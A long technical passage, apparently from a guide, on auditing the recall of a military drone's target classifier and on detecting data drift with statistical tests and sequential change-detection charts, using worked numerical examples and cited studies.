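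The team should therefore report the vehicles it couldn't identify instead of dropping them. Suppose the classifier found 90 of 100 known targets, and 10 more vehicles remain unidentified. If all 10 were targets, recall was 82% (90/110) if the classifier missed them all and 91% (100/110) if it found them all. The unidentified vehicles are probably the best hidden, so the lower figure deserves more attention.

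The army can park its own or captured vehicles under nets and fly the drone over them. It then knows each vehicle's true class and can arrange as many passes as it needs. But its soldiers may hang nets differently than the enemy does, so the team should compare the results with whatever real examples it has.

### Sampling the vehicles that nobody flagged

If a team checks only flagged vehicles, it finds no missed targets, so its calculated recall is 100% however bad the classifier is. The team also has to check a random sample of unflagged vehicles.

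Suppose the drone scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 20% are targets, and works as well as it did at release. It flags 2,200 vehicles, and 1,800 of them are targets. Among the 7,800 unflagged vehicles there are 200 missed targets. The team checks all the flags and one in ten of the rest, and finds about 20 of the missed targets. Each of those stands for ten, so

recall = F / (F + U/s)

where F is the number of flagged targets, U the number of targets in the unflagged sample, and s the share of unflagged vehicles that the team sampled. This gives 1,800 / (1,800 + 20/0.1) = 0.90. If the team forgot to divide by s and simply pooled the vehicles it had checked, it would get 1,800 / 1,820, or 99%.

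The number of misses is small, so chance affects it most. Finding 20 misses is compatible with a long-run average of 12 to 31, so true recall could be from about 0.85 to 0.94. The team could check only one flag in ten and multiply the targets it found by ten. This would hardly widen the range, and it would cut the number of vehicles to identify from 2,980 to 1,000.

This works much less well when targets are rare. At a prevalence of 2%, the same 10,000 vehicles include 9,330 unflagged vehicles, of which only 20 are missed targets. A sample of one in ten unflagged vehicles would contain about two missed targets, and might easily contain none or five.

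The team can improve its chances of finding missed targets by sampling more heavily where it expects them, such as among vehicles near a known enemy base or those that scored just below the cut-off for a flag. Each missed target it finds then counts as one divided by its probability of selection, so a target from a group sampled at one in 100 counts as 100. Every unflagged vehicle must have some chance of selection, because a new form of concealment could give tanks the lowest scores. Finding a single missed target in a thinly sampled group raises the estimate sharply, which is a good reason to take a larger sample from that group before drawing conclusions.

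The team can also take the targets found by scouts and intercepted messages and check which of them the classifier flagged when the drone flew over. This measures recall only for targets that those other sources can find. The result is likely to be too high because it omits vehicles hidden well enough to escape both the scouts and the classifier.

None of these methods is possible if the drone sends back only its flags and deletes everything else. It has to keep a random sample of the unflagged images, and someone has to decide that before the flights.

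### How many targets an audit needs

The smallest audit that can show with 95% confidence that recall is above the floor of 0.80 uses 14 targets and allows no misses. If true recall were 0.80, the probability of finding all 14 would be 0.80¹⁴, or 4.4%, and it would be lower if recall were lower.

However, a good classifier usually fails this test. A classifier with a true recall of 0.90 finds all 14 targets only 23% of the time (0.90¹⁴ ≈ 0.23). A larger audit can allow some misses and still give the same protection against accepting a bad classifier.

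| Targets in the audit | Most misses allowed | Chance that a classifier with recall 0.90 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 23% |
| 30 | 2 | 41% |
| 50 | 5 | 62% |
| 100 | 13 | 88% |
| 200 | 30 | 99% |

If the classifier finds 90 of 100 targets in an audit, the lower bound on its recall is about 0.84, at the same 95% confidence. The classifier passes comfortably, but this leaves only four percentage points for recall to decline before the next audit.

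A team under pressure may be tempted to repeat a small audit until the classifier passes. A classifier with a true recall of 0.80 has about a 20% chance of passing the 14-target test at least once in five attempts. The team should fix the number of targets in advance and report every attempt. If it wants the option to add targets after a bad result, it has to plan for that beforehand and set a stricter pass mark.

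These figures also assume that each target is a separate piece of evidence, which repeated images of one tank are not. With m images of each vehicle and a correlation of ρ between results for the same vehicle, n images are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If the team has 100 images of 10 tanks and the correlation is 0.5, they are worth about 18. An audit that seems to have an 88% chance of passing a good classifier is then closer to the smallest ones in the table, and its lower bound of 0.84 is much too optimistic.

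### Testing each condition separately

Suppose the August audit includes 100 targets, 20 of them under nets.

| | Targets | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vehicles | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Netted vehicles | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 86 | 86% |

The classifier misses half of the 20 netted vehicles, but an officer who saw only the overall figure might renew the approval because that figure is above the floor. The sample is small, so recall for netted vehicles could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, but that whole range is below the floor.

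If the nets work, the enemy will put up more of them. Once half of the targets have nets, overall recall drops to about 73%.

Testing by condition requires many more targets. Suppose the team tests five conditions with 50 targets each, and true recall is 0.90 in all of them. Because each test has a 62% chance of success, all five succeed only 9% of the time. This rises to about 52% with 100 targets per condition and about 95% with 200. Few armies could find 1,000 enemy vehicles to identify every two months, so the team has to concentrate on the conditions that have changed and that matter most to the mission.

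It should choose those conditions from the list of changes before it sees any results. If people instead search the results across enough combinations of colour, road and time of day, they will find a subgroup that looks bad by chance. An unexpected weakness is still worth testing, but on new images.

### Renewing, narrowing or withdrawing approval

The officer can renew the approval if the classifier passes under every condition that the mission needs and no important field remains unknown. An inconclusive audit doesn't count as a pass, so the existing limit stays in force. For example, a team that found only nine targets can't show that recall is above 0.80, even if the classifier flagged all nine.

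Concealment makes the approval hard to narrow. If the officer moves "nets" into the "not covered" column, the drone's users can't tell when they are outside the approval, because they don't see the vehicles that the classifier misses. The officer therefore needs a boundary that people can observe. In the example, the reports of nets all come from one district, so the officer withdraws the approval there and renews it for the other district, where recall on ordinary vehicles was 95%. If a unit then reports nets in the other district, the approval ends there too.

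The new limit runs from the date of the audit images, not the date of the signature. The officer also signs the updated statement, which gives the date and source of each answer so that the next team can tell what "unchanged" meant.

### Threat libraries for electronic warfare

Armed forces already do something similar for aircraft. A combat aircraft identifies a radar by comparing the radar's signal with a library of known signals, stored in *mission data files*. The library goes out of date when an opponent introduces a new radar or changes how an existing one transmits, so specialists collect new signals, rebuild the files, test them and load them onto the aircraft.

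The US Reprogramming Laboratory produces the files for the F-35. An Air Force unit with some Navy staff tests them in the laboratory and in flight, according to what appears to be a Pentagon report reposted in a forum thread, *This really is a turkey isn't it?*. The Pentagon's test office approves the test plans. People who did not build the library therefore also judge it, and a classifier audit needs the same separation.

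Opponents also adapt, and some keep certain radar settings back for wartime. Colonel Craig Andrle, who commanded an F-35 wing that flew near Ukraine in 2022, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that one of the jets did not identify an air-defence system that intelligence indicated was there. He suggested that the system might have been using such a setting. The pilots knew that the jet's library had missed something because they could compare the jet's output with an independent source.

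In its annual report for fiscal 2015, the Pentagon's test office found that the F-35 programme had received $45 million two years earlier to equip the laboratory but had not ordered the equipment in time. As a result, the laboratory was not properly set up to build files for the aircraft's next major software version. An army could make the same mistake with classifiers if it paid for the model but put off providing the people and equipment needed to check it.

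Other F-35 delays concern the aircraft's own software and hardware, so they are weaker evidence about threat libraries. In its fiscal 2024 report, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the test office DOT&E expected full operational testing of the newest version about two years after the first deliveries. In a separate assessment, DOT&E judged that the programme's process for continuously developing and delivering new capabilities "is not working". Air Force officials still blamed software delays for part of a drop in readiness in fiscal 2025, according to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). These delays matter because the library files must work with the aircraft's software, and a new version of one can require new tests of the other.

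Updating a classifier usually requires more retesting than updating a radar library. Engineers can often add a radar to the library as a separate entry without changing the others. But retraining a neural network on netted lorries may also change how it classifies bare tanks, so the team has to test the old conditions again along with the new one.

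## Looking for drift in unlabelled field data

Between audits, the drone scans thousands of vehicles that nobody has identified. A team can often detect a change within days by comparing these unlabelled data with the data from release. Working out whether the classifier has got worse is much harder, and sometimes impossible without labels.

### What the team can compare

The simplest comparison uses raw inputs, meaning pixels or measurements such as brightness. The team can also compare internal features, which are the numbers a neural network computes from an image before it assigns a class. Finally, the team can compare the network's outputs, which are the confidence score (the probability it assigns to "target") and the predicted class (flagged or not flagged).

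Raw inputs change even when only the cloud cover does. Predicted classes change much less, but they give little early warning. If the cut-off for a flag is 0.5 and the typical tank's score drops from 0.95 to 0.60, that tank is still flagged, so the predicted classes don't show the drop.

Ackerman and colleagues use only the scores and predicted classes, so their method works even if nobody can retrieve the images. To test it, they trained classifiers with one class left out, then mixed images of that class into the incoming data. In one run on small photographs of animals and vehicles, the method detected the change reliably once the left-out class made up 7% of the images. Average confidence can rise or fall in such cases, so a team should look for any change in the scores, not only a fall.

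The old data in these comparisons should be test images, because a classifier is usually more confident about images it trained on. They should also come from the same season as the new data, or most of the differences the team finds will be due to weather.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

This test compares one number at a time, for example brightness. For each value z, the team works out what share of the old images has a brightness of z or less, and does the same for the new images. The test statistic is the widest gap between the two shares:

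D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose 60% of the old images have a brightness of 100 or less, but only 35% of the new ones do. If the gap is no wider at any other brightness, D is 0.25. With 100 images in each set, chance alone would produce a D above about 0.19 only 5% of the time, so this is good evidence of a change. With 50 images in each set, that threshold rises to about 0.27, and the same gap could be due to chance.

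With 100,000 images in each set, the limit drops to 0.006, and the test will detect changes far too small to matter. A drone that films 30 frames a second soon collects that many images, but most of them are near-copies, so the team should count each vehicle once.

A team that tests 32 of a network's internal features for drift at the 5% level will often get a false alarm from at least one. With the Bonferroni correction, the team tests each feature at a stricter level, 5% divided by 32.

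Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2024), in *McUDI*, attribute many of the test's false alarms to features that hardly affect the model's answers, so they test only the features that matter most to the model. On models that predict failures of computing jobs and hard disks, this needed about 30,000 and 260,000 fewer labels, respectively, than periodic retraining, with similar performance. For the drone, though, the features that would reveal a net may never have been useful to the classifier, so this method might not test them.

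### The population stability index

Banks use this index to monitor credit-scoring models. The team sorts the old scores into a few categories and compares each category's old share p with its new share q:

index = Σ (q − p) · ln(q / p)

Suppose that at release 50% of vehicles had low scores, 30% had medium scores and 20% had high scores. The shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Category | Old share | New share | Contribution |
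|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 · ln(0.80) = 0.022 |
| Middling | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 · ln(1.50) = 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

By convention, a value below 0.1 means the data are stable, 0.1 to 0.25 means a moderate change, and anything higher means a large change. The example therefore counts as stable, even though the share of high-scoring vehicles has risen by half.

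The customary thresholds are rules of thumb. They don't come from any calculation of how much accuracy a model loses, and they take no account of sample size. If nothing has changed, the index still averages about

(B − 1) · (1/n + 1/m)

where B is the number of categories and n and m are the sizes of the old and new samples. With ten categories and 100 vehicles in each sample, that is 0.18, so data that haven't changed at all would usually count as moderately changed. In the three-category example, chance would produce an index of 0.063 or more about one time in five with 100 vehicles in each sample, but practically never with 10,000. A team that uses the index should work out its own thresholds from its sample sizes.

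### Maximum mean discrepancy

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can miss a change in how features combine. Maximum mean discrepancy compares all the features at once. It needs a measure of similarity between two images, a and b, and a common choice is

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between their features and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The similarity is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. The team then computes

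MMD² = (average similarity of two old images) + (average similarity of two new images) − 2 · (average similarity of an old and a new image)

If old and new images come from the same distribution, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the averages are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.50, the result is 0.30.

To test whether 0.30 could be due to chance, the team pools the images, divides them at random into two sets and recalculates the value, repeating this many times. If 10 of 1,000 random divisions give 0.30 or more, a result this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

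### A classifier that tells old data from new

The team can also train a second classifier, often called a domain classifier, to tell old images from new ones. The team trains it on half of the images and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, it will be right about half the time. With 200 test images, half of them old, it would get 120 or more right by chance only about 3 times in 1,000.

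An analyst can then look at the images that the second classifier most confidently labels as new. If most of them show nets, the team knows to photograph nets for the next audit. If they all have the same smudge in one corner, the lens needs cleaning.

### How well these tests detect a change

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared the methods on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They altered the test set, for example by adding noise to images, rotating them or removing some images of one class, then counted how often each method detected the change. The tests allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm.

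| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier for old and new images | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Chi-squared test on predicted classes | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |

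The best method overall used the probabilities that the original classifier already computes, so it needed almost no extra computation. But with 100 images it missed about half of the changes. Removing some images of one class (a prevalence shift) was especially hard to detect. The best method found it 7% of the time with 100 images and 40% of the time with 1,000.

Some of the changes the tests detected did not make the classifier less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues split photographs of household objects by viewing angle, and the tests easily detected the difference, although the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. The tests even detected a difference between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, where the sixes slant differently.

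To separate harmful changes from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that the second classifier most confidently labels as new, and checking the original classifier on those. This needs few labels, but because these are the most unusual images, the check may underestimate the classifier's accuracy on the whole stream. It may also overestimate accuracy if an enemy is hiding tanks well, because an image of a tank that looks like a bush is not unusual. Rabanser and colleagues say that their approach is no defence against a determined adversary.

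The same idea works for object detectors, which locate objects in an image as well as classifying them. DataEval's *Detect drift with prediction uncertainty*, a guide to a software library, applies a detector trained on everyday scenes to drone images of the sea. It measures how evenly the detector spreads its probability over the possible classes, then compares the change from old to new images with the normal variation between two sets of old images. The ratio was 0.20 for ordinary photographs and 3.43 for the sea images. This is an easy test because the two kinds of image have almost nothing in common. The guide also discards possible detections with a top score of 0.05 or less, so objects that the detector misses completely don't affect the result.

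### Estimating prevalence from predicted classes

If prevalence is the only thing that has changed, the team can calculate the new prevalence from the share of vehicles flagged. With recall r, false-positive rate f and prevalence π, the flagged share is

s = rπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (s − f) / (r − f)

The example classifier flagged 22% of vehicles at release, and (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) gives the correct prevalence of 20%. If it now flags 9%, the estimated prevalence is 0.04 / 0.85, or 4.7%. With 1,000 vehicles, this estimate has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way.

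A wrong assumption usually still gives a plausible prevalence estimate, but sometimes the estimate is impossible. If the drone flagged only 3% of vehicles, for example, the formula would give a prevalence of −2.4%. If the sample is large enough to rule out chance, recall or the false-positive rate must have changed.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence scores

A classifier's scores are *calibrated* if they match the true frequencies, so that 80% of the vehicles with a score of 0.80 are targets. The sum of all the scores then estimates how many targets there are, and the sum over flagged vehicles estimates how many of those targets the classifier flagged. Suppose that among 1,000 vehicles, the 220 flagged ones have an average score of 0.82 and the other 780 have an average of 0.026. Without using any labels, we can estimate that the classifier flagged 180 targets and missed 20, for an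 estimated recall of 0.90.

Another method reuses the old labelled images and gives more weight to the kinds that have become more common. Suppose recall is 0.93 in open fields and 0.63 in woodland, and 10% of the targets at release were in woodland, so overall recall was 0.90. If the drone moves to an area where 40% of targets are in woodland, the estimate becomes 0.6 · 0.93 + 0.4 · 0.63, or 0.81. The team can't use this method for snow if it has no labelled images of snow.

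Both methods assume pure input shift. Suppose an enemy covers 150 tanks with nets and the classifier gives each tank a score of 0.02. The tanks then add 3 to the estimated number of targets instead of 150, and the estimated recall barely changes. The estimate fails because the classifier is confidently wrong, which is when the team most needs a warning.

### Two explanations for the same flags

Suppose again that the share of vehicles flagged falls from 22% to 9%. The enemy may have withdrawn most of its vehicles, and the classifier may be working as well as before. Or the vehicles may all still be there, and the classifier may now be missing three quarters of them.

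| Per 1,000 vehicles | At release | Fewer targets | Lower recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 4.7% | 20% |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Targets flagged | 180 | 42 | 50 |
| Non-targets flagged | 40 | 48 | 40 |
| All flags | 220 | 90 | 90 |
| Targets missed | 20 | 5 | 150 |

These are the two extremes of a range. With the false-positive rate fixed at 0.05, any prevalence and recall that satisfy π(r − 0.05) = 0.04 produce the same 9%, including a prevalence of 10% with a recall of 0.45. If the false-positive rate can also change, even more combinations produce 9%.

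The flagged share can also stay steady while the classifier gets worse. If the enemy doubled its share of the traffic to 40% before an offensive and its camouflage nets cut recall to 0.475, the drone would still flag 22% of the traffic.

In the worst case, no test on the unlabelled images can tell the two explanations apart. Suppose the enemy disguises about three quarters of its vehicles so well that they look just like civilian ones, and only 4.7% of all vehicles still look military. The images then have the same distribution as they would if the enemy had withdrawn and only 4.7% of vehicles were targets, so collecting more images would not help.

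Real disguises are less perfect. Nets are recognisable as nets, so a good test might detect that something new has appeared. But the team would still need to know what was under the nets, and the pixels may not contain that information.

### What would settle it

An extra assumption can settle the question, as long as it is true. If the team knows that targets and civilian vehicles look the same as before, the prevalence formula applies and most of the targets have gone. If it instead knows the prevalence, it can solve the same equation for recall:

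r = (s − f(1 − π)) / π

Suppose scouts and intercepted radio messages show that the enemy still makes up 20% of the traffic. Recall is then (0.09 − 0.04) / 0.20, or 0.25. This assumes that the false-positive rate is still 0.05, which the team would have to check separately.

A small labelled sample is safer, provided that it includes vehicles the drone did not flag. Checking only the flagged vehicles would be slow, because precision is 47% if the enemy has left and 56% if recall has collapsed, and analysts would have to label a couple of hundred flags to tell those apart reliably. The difference is far larger among unflagged vehicles, where about 1 in 190 is a target if the enemy has left and about 1 in 6 if recall has collapsed. In a random sample of 30 unflagged vehicles, analysts would probably find no targets in the first case and about five in the second.

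Thirty labels are enough only to separate these two extremes. If the truth lies between them, the team needs a full labelled audit to measure recall. Still, the team can check 30 vehicles within a day or two of a sudden drop in flags.

### Separating harmful from harmless shifts

Researchers have recently tried to build monitors that raise an alarm only when accuracy falls. Many of the methods are based on disagreement between models. If several models fit the old data well but give different answers on new data, the old data did not determine what the answer should be, and the deployed model's answer may be unreliable.

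In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) create many slightly different versions of a network's last layer. For each batch of new inputs, they record the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the deployed model. They raise an alarm if that rate is higher than in nearly all batches of familiar data.

With batches of 50, the monitor detected 99% of the harmful changes when tissue images came from other hospitals. It detected a subtler change in everyday photographs 74% of the time. A test on the classifier's outputs, the approach that had worked best for Rabanser and colleagues, detected that change 12% of the time. On a small heart-disease dataset, the monitor's detection rate averaged 69% but varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

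They also tested it on hospital records, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. After training on admissions from before 2018, the model lost little or no accuracy in later years, and the monitor raised few alarms. When they trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then tested it on mostly older patients, its accuracy clearly fell, and the monitor detected this. Every other method in the comparison detected it too, so the monitor's main advantage was fewer false alarms.

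In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) studied models that classify rows of a table from a set of labelled examples, without being retrained for each task. They compared a new drift detector with 15 existing ones on seven shifts that lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points and seven that did not.

The new detector briefly retrains the last part of the model to give different answers from before on the new batch, while still giving correct answers on some labelled old examples. If the new batch resembles the old data, this retraining makes the model worse on the old examples. If the new batch is different, the model can change its answers there and still get the old examples right, so an unusually small error on the old examples triggers the alarm.

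Many of the existing detectors caught the harmful shifts because they raised an alarm at almost any change. Maximum mean discrepancy flagged at least 91% of batches in six of the seven harmful shifts, but it also gave a false alarm on essentially every batch in five of the seven harmless ones. In one income dataset, accuracy had risen by 9.4 points, yet 12 of the 15 detectors raised an alarm practically every time.

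The better version of the new detector caught at least 99% of batches in each of six harmful shifts and 71% in the seventh. It raised far fewer false alarms on some of the harmless shifts, but on two of them it also raised a false alarm every time. These figures may somewhat overstate its performance, because the researchers tuned one setting for each dataset using examples of the shift. They report similar average detection with a fixed setting.

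Such false alarms are unavoidable to some extent. If e(x) is the probability that the classifier is wrong about input x, and the relation between input and class is fixed, then

change in error = Σ [P_new(x) − P_old(x)] · e(x)

Accuracy falls only if inputs shift towards those the classifier tends to get wrong. If one drone starts filming more open fields and another more dark woodland, their inputs may change by the same amount, but accuracy may rise for the first and fall for the second. A monitor without labels can measure the change in inputs but not e(x), the classifier's error rate on input x, which must be guessed.

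For military use, the test's exclusions matter more than its scores. Nguyen and colleagues put pure prevalence shift, concept shift and adversarial inputs outside its scope, which rules out decoys and much deliberate camouflage. Their monitor could still help detect drift caused by a move to a new district or a worn-out camera.

Another approach is to reproduce an observed change on old data with known labels and measure its effect on the model, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) do in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. They treat changes in the population separately from faults in the data pipeline, which generally gave better estimates of performance in experiments with simulated faults. If the drone's video link has started to compress images more heavily, for example, the team can compress its labelled test images in the same way and count how many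 targets the classifier still flags. The team can't reproduce a change it hasn't noticed, such as a new kind of camouflage.

### Adding a few labels

A second model can also estimate where the first one goes wrong. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes one such method, from Amoukou and colleagues (2024). But in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out that methods without any labels can limit false alarms only by relying on calibration assumptions that are hard to validate.

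Their own method combines many machine-made labels with a few true ones. In its simplest form,

estimated error = (error on unlabelled data, judged by machine labels) + (true error on the labelled sample − error on that sample, judged by machine labels)

Suppose a larger model at the drone's base labels 10,000 vehicles, and the drone's classifier disagrees with it on 6% of them. People then label 200 more vehicles from the same flights. The classifier is wrong about 12% of these but disagrees with the larger model on only 7%, so using the larger model's labels understates the error by 5 percentage points. Adding this to the 6% gives an estimated error of 11%.

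Even large errors in the larger model's labels make the estimate less precise without biasing it, because the labelled sample corrects for them on average. As in an audit, though, the sample has to be random and include unflagged vehicles.

For the drone, recall matters more than overall error. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to recall and the false-positive rate.

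*Detecting Concept Drift in Object Detection Models*, by Garcia-Rubio and Heck, describes work with the US Army Research Laboratory that used human feedback directly. The researchers took a YOLO detector, a widely used type of network that finds and classifies objects in one pass. It had been trained on thousands of images. They ran it on 200 more, and people corrected its answers. The system used the images, the detector's confidence and the corrections to calculate a "Drift Avoidance Value" for each kind of object, such as tanks or people, to warn users of drift. Retraining with the 200 corrected images raised accuracy by 3%.

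The study is valuable as a military example, and using a separate value for each kind of object prevents an average from hiding one bad class. But the 3% gain is weak evidence. On a test of 200 images, it would be about six images, which could be luck. If the researchers tested on the same images they had used for retraining, the gain would be little guide to performance on new ones. It also measures the effect of retraining and doesn't show how often the warning was right.

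To correct missed targets as well as false alarms, people need to see the full frame and not only cut-out images of flagged vehicles.

### Computing power and radio links

Some of these methods require too much computation for a small drone. Maximum mean discrepancy compares every image with every other, so 1,000 old and 1,000 new images require about two million comparisons, and ten times as many images require a hundred times as many comparisons. Rabanser and colleagues stopped at 1,000 images for this reason. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test requires less computation because it only requires sorting a list of numbers.

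Methods that retrain a model for every batch also need more computing power than a drone may have to spare. The 2025 monitor from Nguyen and colleagues avoids this by running the existing network once for each input and doing a little extra arithmetic. It also doesn't need the training data on board, so an enemy who captures the drone won't find the training images.

The alternative is to send data back to base, which has plenty of computing power, but the radio link may be slow or jammed. At 100 kilobytes each, 10,000 vehicle images take up a gigabyte, which would take more than two hours to send at one megabit per second. The confidence scores for the same vehicles fit into about 10 kilobytes. A table that counts how many scores fall into each of 20 ranges takes less than 100 bytes, so a drone could send it even over a very poor link.

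Analysts can't label a table of scores, however, so if the scores change, analysts need images to find out why. They can use the random sample of images that the drone keeps for audits, but only after the drone lands.

The enemy will shoot down or jam some drones, most likely where its forces are strongest, and those may be the places where it has put the most effort into camouflage. The data that reach the base then come mainly from quieter areas, and could look stable while the classifier is failing elsewhere. The team should count the flights that returned no data in each district, and treat the classifier's performance as unknown in districts with many of them, even if the rest of the data look normal.

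## Deciding when a change should raise an alarm

A team that compares field data with release data every day needs a rule for how large a difference should raise an alarm. A rule that is too sensitive will cause constant false alarms, while one that is not sensitive enough may leave the drone flying for weeks with a classifier that no longer works.

### Why a one-off test fails when run daily

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it on unchanged data. If the team tests ten independent measures every day, the chance of at least one false alarm each day is

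1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

The first false alarm then comes after two and a half days on average, and fewer than 3% of weeks pass without one. Even with only one measure, a daily check at this level will almost certainly give a false alarm within a year, as Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working*.

Teams often test all the data collected so far, so each test reuses the data from the one before. Ackerman and colleagues simulated this with 100 random numbers, testing after the 20th and after every later one. At least one of the 81 tests gave a false alarm in 23% of simulations. The figure would have been 98.4% if each test had used separate data, but 23% is still more than four times the intended 5%.

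The Bonferroni correction requires the team to know in advance how many tests it will run, which it can't know for a monitor with no end date. The team could give each later test a smaller share of the 5%, but Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, show that this makes the tests much worse at detecting real changes.

### False alarms and detection delay

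Two averages are useful for describing a monitor. The *average time to false alarm* is how long the monitor runs, on average, on unchanged data before raising an alarm. The *detection delay* is the average time between a real change and the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold lengthens both.

How often a monitor raises false alarms depends partly on how many observations it processes each day. At one false alarm per 100 observations, a drone that scans 200 vehicles a day would produce two a day. Ackerman and colleagues suggest that a monitor may need to average 5,000 observations between false alarms before people can trust it, which for this drone is 25 days.

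The time before a false alarm also varies widely around its average. In an example from the software maker SigmaXL, a chart averages about 370 samples before a false alarm, but the median is 255.

### The cumulative-sum chart

The statistician E. S. Page published this method in 1954, and it has its own international standard, ISO's *Control charts* (2021). It adds up small deviations that a daily test would dismiss one at a time. To detect a fall, the team calculates

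S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + (μ − x_t) − k)

where μ is the normal value, x_t is today's value and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it reaches a threshold h. Because the sum can't go below zero, a few weeks of high values can't hide a later fall.

The example classifier normally flags 0.22 of vehicles. Suppose the share drops to 0.19, the allowance is 0.015 and the threshold is 0.06. Each day adds 0.22 − 0.19 − 0.015 = 0.015, so the sum goes from 0.015 to 0.030, 0.045 and 0.060, and the alarm comes on the fourth day. The allowance is half the fall that the team wants to detect, which is the default in JMP, a statistics program. (JMP signals only when the sum exceeds the threshold, so its alarm would come on the fifth day.)

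If prevalence is still 20% and the false-positive rate is still 0.05, a fall in the flagged share to 0.19 means that recall has dropped from 0.90 to 0.75, below the floor of 0.80.

The share varies from day to day. With 200 vehicles a day, its standard deviation is about 0.03, so a single day at 0.19 is not unusual. The table gives approximate averages for different thresholds, assuming the vehicles are independent.

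| Threshold | Time to false alarm | Delay after a fall to 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 11 days | 2.4 days |
| 0.06 | 40 days | 4.2 days |
| 0.10 | 200 days | 6.9 days |
| 0.15 | 1,200 days | 10 days |

Raising the threshold from 0.06 to 0.15 makes false alarms about 30 times rarer and adds only six days to the delay. A simpler chart could use each day's share separately and raise an alarm when it is three standard deviations below normal. Its false alarms would be about as rare as those in the last row, but it would take about two months to detect the fall.

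The chart misses small changes such as a fall to 0.21, which is less than the allowance and so doesn't build up in the sum. The team also needs a second sum to detect rises, which decoys or unfamiliar civilian lorries could cause. As *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) points out, the standard theory assumes that people know the distribution of the data both before and after the change. The army knows only the distribution at release, because the later one depends on what the enemy does.

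### Adaptive windows

A team that compares the past week with the month before is guessing how quickly conditions change. ADWIN, the method Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) present in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, sets the length of the comparison from the data. It keeps a window of recent values and looks for a point that splits the window into an older and a newer part with clearly different averages. If it finds one, it reports a change and drops the older part. The window therefore grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change.

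In the simplest version, the averages must differ by more than

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total and δ is the accepted chance of a false alarm. With δ = 0.05 and equal parts, detecting a fall from 0.22 to 0.19 requires about 16,000 vehicles on each side of the change, or 82 days at 200 vehicles a day. Detecting a fall to 0.09 requires about 700 on each side, or less than four days. More refined versions need somewhat less data.

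Farran notes that ADWIN's limit on false alarms applies to one window, not to the whole stream, so false alarms still accumulate. Ackerman and colleagues use a related method that also tries every split but raises its threshold as more data arrive. This keeps the chance of a false alarm the same at each step, so the team can choose the average time between false alarms.

### Test martingales

A test martingale works like a series of bets that the data have changed. An imaginary bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each new vehicle, at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. No strategy makes money on average in a fair game, so if the bettor gets rich, the data have probably changed.

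In the *conformal* version, the software scores how unusual each vehicle is and calculates p, the share of scores so far that are at least as high. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. A simple bet on unusual vehicles multiplies the money by 1.5 − p, which then averages 1, making the bet fair. But if every vehicle after a change had a p of 0.2, the money would grow by 30% with each vehicle and pass 100 after 18.

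Suppose the team raises an alarm when the money reaches 100, and let q be the chance of a false alarm, meaning that the money ever reaches 100 although nothing has changed. A bettor who stopped at that point would have at least 100 with probability q, and so at least 100q on average. In a fair game the average can't exceed the starting 1, so q can't be more than 1%. This limit holds however long the monitor runs and however often people look at it. If the team ran a martingale on each of ten measures, it could keep the total chance of a false alarm to at most 1% by setting each threshold at 1,000.

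The guarantee assumes that the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of the vehicles would have been equally likely. Independent vehicles from an unchanging distribution meet this condition, but traffic that differs between day and night does not. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so the monitor may be slow to detect a real change, or may miss it entirely if the change doesn't affect the scores.

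Detection can be very fast if the scores respond to the change. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses martingales to decide when a model needs retraining. Three of its martingales began to rise sharply soon after a change and reached about 10⁷⁰.

A bettor who has lost nearly all their money during a long quiet period may take a long time to recover after a change. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure avoids this delay by adding a new bettor at every step and summing all the bettors' money. Its guarantee is weaker, because an alarm threshold of 100 ensures only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 observations, which could be half a day for the drone.

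### Monitors that use true classes

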